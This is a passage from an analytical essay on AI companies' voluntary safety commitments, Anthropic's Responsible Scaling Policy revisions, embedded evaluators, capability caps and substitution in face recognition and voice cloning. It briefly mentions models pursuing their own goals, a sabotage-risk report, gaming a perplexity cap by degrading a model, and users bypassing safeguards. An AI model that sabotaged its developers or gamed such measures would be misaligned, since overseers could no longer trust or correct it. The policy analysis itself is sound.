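| Research risks to society and support safety teams | 55% |
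| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have experts attack the models to find dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*) | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Wang and colleagues list Palantir among 11 companies that scored nothing on weight security, but their table shows it with full marks, so the last average depends on which is correct. The top average is inflated because companies that make no audio or visual models received the points automatically. The average among the eight that make them was 83.9%.

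Weak security for model weights undermines other kinds of restraint, since a company achieves little by withholding a model that someone can steal. But the low score for security may partly reflect secrecy. The companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for the lack of evidence about rewards for reporting flaws, because a company that offers them wants outsiders to know. The eight companies that published no evidence of such a scheme for their AI systems probably had none.

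Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a documented step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with the child-safety organisation Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because it had promised to. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams real resources or authority.

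The White House created no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for ignoring them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and US medical device regulation, and rates voluntary commitments by AI developers as having the weakest design. It includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

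### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google promised to rule out some uses of AI entirely, which goes further than promising to take precautions. Thousands of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage, and Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), which listed uses the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

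The promise applied regardless of what Google's rivals did, but it allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. It seems to have contributed to Google's decision in October 2018 to withdraw from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

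On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the list with promises of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". In *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025), senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis explained the change by pointing to a global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. The new wording is much harder to check, because people can disagree about what oversight is appropriate, whereas evidence that Google was building a weapon would have shown that it had broken the old pledge.

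The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. When most of an industry drops the same promise, each company risks losing fewer customers by dropping it, because those who object have few alternatives. Some limits survived, though, such as Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude.

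### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Once a model could do certain things, such as substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, the company had to have stricter protection against misuse and theft. If its protections could not keep up, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (Anthropic, 2023), where *scaling* means making models more capable. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

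At first the promise hardly depended on rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could lead to a "race to the bottom". The policy did make an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the second version widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. Most readers missed the exception, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still opened with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

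On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the more ambitious industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without conditions, but its promises about its most powerful future models depend on what its competitors do.

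| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
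| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

Under the second promise, Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one rival is careless. The company also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The term "highly capable" covers only models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

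In a post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly in what it called an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. For instance, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

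These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but every company in a race can use it, and Anthropic had explicitly rejected a version of it in 2023. The company conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

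So Anthropic changed its promise before the terms ever required it to pause. The timing was still awkward, because two weeks earlier Anthropic (2026) had written on its policy updates page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, the company would have had to show in writing how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing its own goals if that threshold was crossed. The new policy has a single, higher threshold for automated research and does not require this, although Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its latest model.

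A promise can do some good before a company abandons it. Anthropic says the old policy forced it to develop filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, which it began using in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. But Anthropic had already adjusted the policy's terms in the month it activated the stricter safeguards, narrowing the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that these insiders were too few to affect the risk much, and that misuse was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from theft.

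Williams and Freund at first disliked the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy but came to view it more favorably. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months, which also cover some internal models. However, a pause would have alarmed the public and perhaps led governments to act. A report concluding that the risk is too high would probably do neither if the company continued anyway.

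The new policy also relies heavily on goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself. By April, Anthropic had met two of them, which were to launch some ambitious security research projects and to complete an internal report. That month it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to pause, so this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold Anthropic to.

### What the change cost Anthropic

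According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Consumers seem not to have minded. Claude's downloads jumped within days, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the company's widely reported refusal evidently mattered more to them than a change in a technical policy.

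The most prominent criticism came nine months later, on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* with a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Max Tegmark signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

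The center charged that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself but advertises such work to investors as a core advantage, that it "quietly" dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic did drop the commitment, but "quietly" is unfair, since it announced the new policy and explained its reasons the same day. The lobbying charge is more contested. In October the press obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and omitted some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that anyone who circulates a bill is understood to be asking for what is in it, and he considered the terms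 poor.

The statement did not visibly deter investors. *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter, reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest initial public offering ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Investors had only a day to consider the statement, and nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without it, but any reduction in price was too small to prevent a record offering.

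The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company. A rival that had never promised to pause could not face this criticism. If people punish companies for breaking promises but not for declining to make them, a cautious executive may decide to promise nothing.

### Promises that head off a law

A company may also make a promise in order to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) analysed this motive in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, using pollution as their example. In their model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a law. Companies can prevent the campaign by cutting just enough pollution that a law is no longer worth the cost of lobbying for it.

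Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would bring the public a benefit worth 100 and that campaigning for it would cost 30. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with 70. If companies voluntarily provide slightly more than 70, a law would add less than the 30 it costs to win, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up slightly better off than if it had campaigned for the law, and the companies avoid the full expense of complying with it. But if campaigning costs 80, companies need to provide only a little more than 20, so voluntary restraint weakens as a law becomes harder to win.

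Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested the idea on emissions of toxic chemicals in US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was. Emissions fell faster where more people belonged to such groups, as the theory predicts. But members could also have put pressure on companies as customers or neighbours, so the result does not show that fear of regulation was the cause.

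The theory implies that AI companies' promises should be strongest when legislation looks likely. The White House commitments fit, since companies made them in 2023 as a stopgap until regulation, and so do the later retreats. Google dropped its weapons pledge two weeks after President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Anthropic cited the political climate for its own retreat. But the order had never threatened to ban Google from making weapons, and Anthropic also said that without a law its rivals would not match its restraint. Anthropic's second explanation and the theory both predict that promises weaken when the threat of regulation fades, so the timing of the retreats doesn't favor either one.

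Public pressure also depends on people seeing the harm. US law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, so campaigners could tell whether voluntary cuts were real. AI companies publish no comparable figures, and nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. A company might therefore prevent a campaign with visible measures, such as labels on AI-generated images, while doing little about dangers that voters cannot see.

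Voluntary promises do not always prevent laws. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to write and publish safety frameworks like those companies first adopted voluntarily. Legislators used the voluntary frameworks as a model, but they mainly copied the duty to have and publish a policy, which is the easier part for a company that already has one.

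### The Responsible Care programme

If companies make promises partly for appearance, it matters whether they behave differently afterwards. The US chemical industry is a good test because outsiders can compare the emissions of companies that made a promise with those of companies that did not. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt safety and environmental codes but had no explicit penalties for falling short.

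King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed thousands of US chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 to study Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. A company with a poor record could benefit from other members' reputations by joining, and without penalties it could keep that benefit while changing little.

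The scores for the White House commitments seem to show the opposite. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74.4%, while the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. But Wang and colleagues measured what companies had published at one point in time, whereas King and Lenox measured how emissions changed over a decade. The forum's members are also among the largest AI developers, with the most staff to write reports, and might have scored as highly without joining. Nobody has yet done a study like King and Lenox's on AI companies, because nobody has a consistent record of the harm caused by members and non-members.

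A small group of AI developers might watch one another more closely than hundreds of chemical companies did, but Responsible Care is still a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of better conduct.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company kept its commitments, much as bank supervisors work inside some banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Around the same time the company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

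On October 15 Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. METR has six people there, with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups also publish independently, within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

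METR's first report under the new arrangement came out on November 5 and showed how much the power to redact matters. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what they are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on much of what it saw.

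Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, that it has close social ties to AI company staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself had disclosed those ties and that it shares a building with some employees of AI developers. An auditor of company accounts would have to meet stricter independence rules. METR also has less power than bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss and who can order it to change. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it then has to rely on customers, investors and governments to react.

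Even so, this is a clear improvement on the White House commitments, which researchers could check using only what companies chose to publish. It could also make conditional promises more useful. Anthropic has promised to match its rivals' safeguards if it has strong evidence about them. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement. But evidence about safety often reveals how a company builds its models, and Anthropic redacted such details to keep them from competitors.

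### A common limit on capability

OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026 that developers jointly limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, from Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, no developer would pass each successive limit without showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A shared limit would answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, because its rivals would have to stop at the same point.

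Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives the correct continuation a probability of one in ten at every step has a perplexity of 10, while a better predictor that gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on the same set of texts until they had shown their safeguards were adequate. This measure is appealing because it is a single number and tends to improve as developers train larger models on more text.

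Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable. For example, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, since a company might make its model slightly worse at predicting the test passages while leaving its useful skills intact.

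His remaining objection is the most serious for safety. If the limit covered only text prediction, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would remain unrestricted. The agreement could then steer companies towards the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in the summer.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but these objections don't depend on that, and he made the idea easier for others to test by publishing Anthropic's figures. The objections apply more to using perplexity as the only measure than to a joint limit itself. Limiting the computing power used in training instead would be easier to verify in some ways, but Kaplan reports that better methods have driven most of the recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company could therefore build stronger models while staying under a fixed limit.

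A combination of tests would be harder to game, but companies would have to agree on how to weigh the results. Each would also have an interest in choosing tests on which its own models looked weak. The companies would need legal advice, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Embedded assessors could take the measurements, but they could not stop a company that exceeded the limit, and the agreement would bind only the companies that signed it.

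## What happens when other suppliers offer what one company withholds

When companies that sign a joint limit turn buyers away, those buyers can try other suppliers. *Substitution* occurs when someone else supplies what one company withholds. If it is quick and complete, the company that held back loses money without making anyone safer.

Other suppliers can undo one company's restraint when someone else can rebuild the system, people still want it, and at least one supplier has little reputation to lose. Reputation matters because, in the simplified condition, a company holds back if *q* × *L* × *V* > *g*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any seller would gain $20 million (*g*) from a product that identifies strangers from a photograph, and that the chance of a scandal (*q*) is 0.9. A large company that would lose 5% (*L*) of its $1 billion in future profits (*V*) in a scandal has an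 expected loss of $45 million, so it holds back. A start-up with future profits of $10 million has an expected loss of at most $9 million, even if a scandal would wipe out all of those profits, so it sells. The start-up's gain also grows when larger competitors stay out.

When a rival replaces only part of what a company withholds, total harm can fall or rise, depending on how careful the rival is and how many users it picks up. Suppose a careful company's product would do 10 units of harm a year, and a careless rival's would do 30 with the same number of users. If the careful company withholds its product and the rival picks up a fifth of those users, the harm falls from 10 to 6. If the rival picks up half of them, the harm rises to 15.

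### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even if every supplier means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. The step happens too often, because whoever most overrates its benefits decides for all the others. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, thought a few would do little harm and imported them in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

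Even when each supplier is likely to hold back, it can be unlikely that all of them will. If ten suppliers each independently have a 0.9 probability of holding back, the probability that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Raising that to 0.9 would require each supplier to hold back with a probability of about 0.99. If one company makes its own restraint certain, the probability that all ten hold back rises only from 0.35 to 0.39. If all ten reconsider independently every year, the probability that they all hold back three years in a row is about 0.04.

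In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, releasing a system has a true value *V* for the world, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each of *N* suppliers estimates this value with a random error and releases if the estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*, a supplier wrongly releases a harmful system with probability

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*),

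and the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone supplier makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one supplier makes it rises to about 50% with four suppliers and 82% with ten. The model assumes that no supplier is greedy or biased, but real suppliers also stand to make money, so it probably understates the problem for AI companies.

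The formula assumes that the suppliers' errors are independent. Companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities may well misjudge a system in the same way. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, they would all hold back with probability 0.9 instead of 0.35, but in the remaining 10% of cases all ten would release the system.

An agreed norm is more useful than a tendency among suppliers to make the same errors. If the ten suppliers agreed to follow a majority vote, and each independently favoured release with probability 0.1, a majority would favour release about once in 6,800 cases. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But majority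 voting works only if those who lose the vote comply. If release requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic supplier can block a useful system.

Suppliers can also correct for the curse without talking to one another. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that a person's decision to go ahead matters only if everyone else has held back, in which case the others probably saw a danger. Suppose 15 scientists could each publish a risky paper, and each judges correctly 75% of the time. If they all follow their own judgement, the chance that someone publishes a harmful paper is 99%. If they all consider why the others might have held back, a scientist who thinks publication is good goes ahead only about 15% of the time, and the chance falls to about 43%. A majority vote would cut it to about 2%. This reasoning helps only among people who want the same outcome, so it gives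 a supplier who cares mainly about sales no reason to wait.

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the race model, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he writes that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most where no such tests follow, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he considers future AI an example of all three.

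Holding back is not always right either. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority. They also concede that a vote among officials would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, which showed that the US position in Vietnam was hopeless. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends unilateral action in general. A company that sells what its rivals withhold may therefore have judged the risks better than they did, so whether substitution is harmful depends on the product.

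### Face search after Google declined to offer it

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a conference that the company had built face recognition software but withheld it for privacy reasons, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* The software would have let a phone identify people from a photograph, but only if they had added their own picture to a database. Earlier that month Schmidt had said that building a face database would be "crossing the creepy line" and predicted that some other company would cross it, as Newser's *Google* (2011) reported.

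Clearview AI, an American start-up founded in 2017, copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites without asking the people in them. It sells police a search engine that compares a face with this collection. PimEyes, which began in Poland at about the same time, offers face search to the public through a website.

Face search met all the conditions for substitution. Researchers had published good face-recognition methods, and pictures were available on the web. Police wanted the product, and neither start-up had a large business to protect. The substitutes were also more intrusive than the software Google had withheld, because they covered people who had never agreed to be included.

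About six years passed between Schmidt's remarks and the start of these companies. Google's decision may have contributed to the delay, but face recognition also became much more accurate in the mid-2010s, when researchers began to use large neural networks. A start-up might not have been able to build a useful face search of the whole web much earlier, whatever Google did.

### The promises of June 2020

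During protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted their face recognition software in a single week in June 2020 (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). IBM's restriction was the broadest, since it stopped offering general-purpose face recognition to anyone. Amazon barred police from using its software for one year, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (Fortune, 2020). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020).

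| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more general-purpose face recognition software | In 2023 IBM took a British government contract for a biometric system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | No police use for one year | In May 2021 Amazon extended the ban until further notice |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until a national law exists | Congress has not passed such a law, so the promise still applies on its own terms |

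IBM gave up little, because its face recognition business was already minimal, according to The Hustle's *Big Tech is social distancing from facial recognition, sort of*. Amazon gave no reason for its extension, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, but Congress had not passed the rules Amazon was waiting for. Amazon's and Microsoft's promises covered only police. The phrase "police departments in the United States" may not include a federal body such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and outsiders cannot easily check whom either company supplies.

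American police could still get face recognition from other suppliers. Officers at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020, a month before the three announcements, according to Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*. In 2026, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. It had already been using the software for months, according to Kimery (2026) in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*. ICE is also a Clearview customer. Techdirt reports that a leaked document describes face recognition apps among the surveillance tools available across the agency.

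These purchases show that police could get face recognition whether or not the large companies sold it, and that Clearview kept finding customers for six years despite heavy criticism. They do not prove that police switched to Clearview because Amazon and Microsoft had withdrawn, and the Nashville officers plainly did not switch for that reason. Government agencies can also pass the technology on. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (June 2026) reported that ICE planned to give its own tool to thousands of police officers.

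### Axon's body cameras

Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, held back for longer. In June 2019 its chief executive, Rick Smith, ruled out adding face recognition to the cameras in the foreseeable future, on the advice of an ethics board the company had set up. Thompson's (2019) *Axon announces it will not add facial recognition to body-worn video* reported that the board had investigated for a year and concluded that the technology was not reliable enough. It wanted much higher accuracy and equal performance across races before anyone used face recognition on body cameras. Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that the board also refused to endorse any system that users could customise completely.

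Axon returned to the idea in December 2025 with a trial in Edmonton, Canada. Up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with a list of 6,341 people and a separate list of 724 people wanted on serious criminal warrants. The officers did not see the matches, which staff analysed later at the station. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch, according to Police1. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025), he wrote that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology "was not ready for responsible use", and that the company still put ethics before deployment.

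A former chair of Axon's ethics board told the Associated Press that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny, the Daily Herald reported. Most of the board had resigned in 2022 over a separate plan for drones armed with Tasers, so the people who had stopped the company in 2019 could no longer object from inside. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the Edmonton police had not obtained approval for the trial, according to Biometric Update.

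Axon's restraint nevertheless lasted more than six years, during which face recognition on body cameras did not become normal in North American policing. Substitution was harder than in face search, where Clearview needed only software and pictures from the web. A company competing with Axon would have had to persuade police forces to replace their cameras. But the pledge covered only Axon's own products, so it did not prevent a force from running a still image from a recording through another company's software. Three forces in Ontario already used face recognition from the French company Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*.

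### Voice cloning

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and explained why it would not release the model widely. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) cites the danger of impersonation, especially in an election year. A few partners could use the model if they obtained each speaker's explicit consent and told listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their users create voices. OpenAI also said that any wide release should include a check that the speaker had agreed and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

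OpenAI withheld only part of what its Voice Engine model could do. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company built the model in late 2022 and had used it since September 2023 for ChatGPT's own voices, which it based on professional actors. OpenAI could therefore earn money from the model without letting customers copy any person's voice they chose.

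By then other companies had been selling voice cloning for more than a year. ElevenLabs at first let anonymous users clone voices for free. Fortune (2023) reported that within weeks people were sharing fake recordings, such as one of the actress Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*, and that the company began to require payment details. In January 2024 someone used its software to imitate President Biden in automated calls that told people in New Hampshire not to vote. Investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion that month, according to Entrepreneur, despite its earlier scandals.

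ElevenLabs became more careful about famous voices, perhaps because it now had a reputation to protect. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May that a nonprofit had tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six popular tools. ElevenLabs refused to imitate the American and British politicians but imitated those from continental Europe. It had in effect adopted part of the no-go list that OpenAI recommended.

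Ordinary people had less protection. In 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports used six products to try to clone an employee's voice from existing recordings.

| Product | What it asked for | Price of a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box confirming the right to use the voice | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Free |
| Resemble AI | A live recording, but testers could play old audio from a computer | $1 |
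| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a consent statement | Free |

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami counts five, because Resemble AI's check was also easy to evade. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study was small and relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves, and that some did not answer. The study is good evidence that unauthorised cloning was easy, but it did not measure how often people did it.

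A careless supplier can weaken a careful one's safeguards, such as the spoken consent statement that Descript requires. According to NBC, the statement is difficult to fake except by cloning the voice with another service. Five such services are available, so an impostor could make the fake statement for a dollar or less and upload it to Descript.

OpenAI now sells voice cloning, but only to some customers. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced wider access for "eligible customers", who had to contact the company's sales team. The same restriction was still in place in October 2026. A customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, along with a sample of the same voice, and each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. Any customer of OpenAI's API can create a voice from a written description,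 although the rules forbid requests to imitate a named person. OpenAI's instructions describe the consent check that it called for in 2024 but do not mention a no-go list.

OpenAI has withheld the most dangerous function from the general public for more than two years since announcing it. Impostors could get a similar tool elsewhere throughout that time, so the direct benefit was probably small. But OpenAI avoided supplying a tool for fraud itself, which protected its reputation and perhaps its legal position.

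### What a large company's absence can still change

Defenders of restraint reply that a substitute is rarely as good as the original. When a large company stays out, the remaining suppliers may charge more or offer something worse. The product may also take longer to reach a mass audience, which gives legislators time to act. The main argument for withholding powerful AI models that open-weight developers will eventually match is that it creates a similar delay.

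Voice cloning gives little support to the claims about price and quality. In 2025, four of the six products that Consumer Reports tested were free. Many services needed only a few seconds of audio to make a clone, and detection software often failed to tell a cloned voice from a real one. The tools were already good enough for fraud, though OpenAI's entry might have improved them further.

The absence of Amazon and Microsoft may have made face search more expensive for police. The Bureau of Indian Affairs published a sole-source notice, meaning it intended to buy from Clearview without inviting other bids, and a supplier with no serious competitor can usually charge more. The notice alone does not prove that their absence raised prices, because Clearview's huge collection of photographs also sets it apart from other suppliers.

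The best evidence of delay comes from Axon, whose customers could not easily replace its cameras. Google's decision probably had a different benefit. Billions of people use its products, and many would have tried a face-search button if their phone had come with one, whereas PimEyes reaches only people who look for it. Google may therefore have prevented a great deal of casual use, but a determined stalker can still identify a stranger.

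Restraint has a poor record of winning time for new laws. Congress did not act during Amazon's one-year ban. US regulators banned automated calls with AI-generated voices in February 2024, before OpenAI had announced Voice Engine. They were reacting to the harm already done by the fake Biden calls, which were made with a substitute product. In its announcement, OpenAI also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. More than a year later, in July 2025, Sam Altman warned a Federal Reserve conference that some still did.

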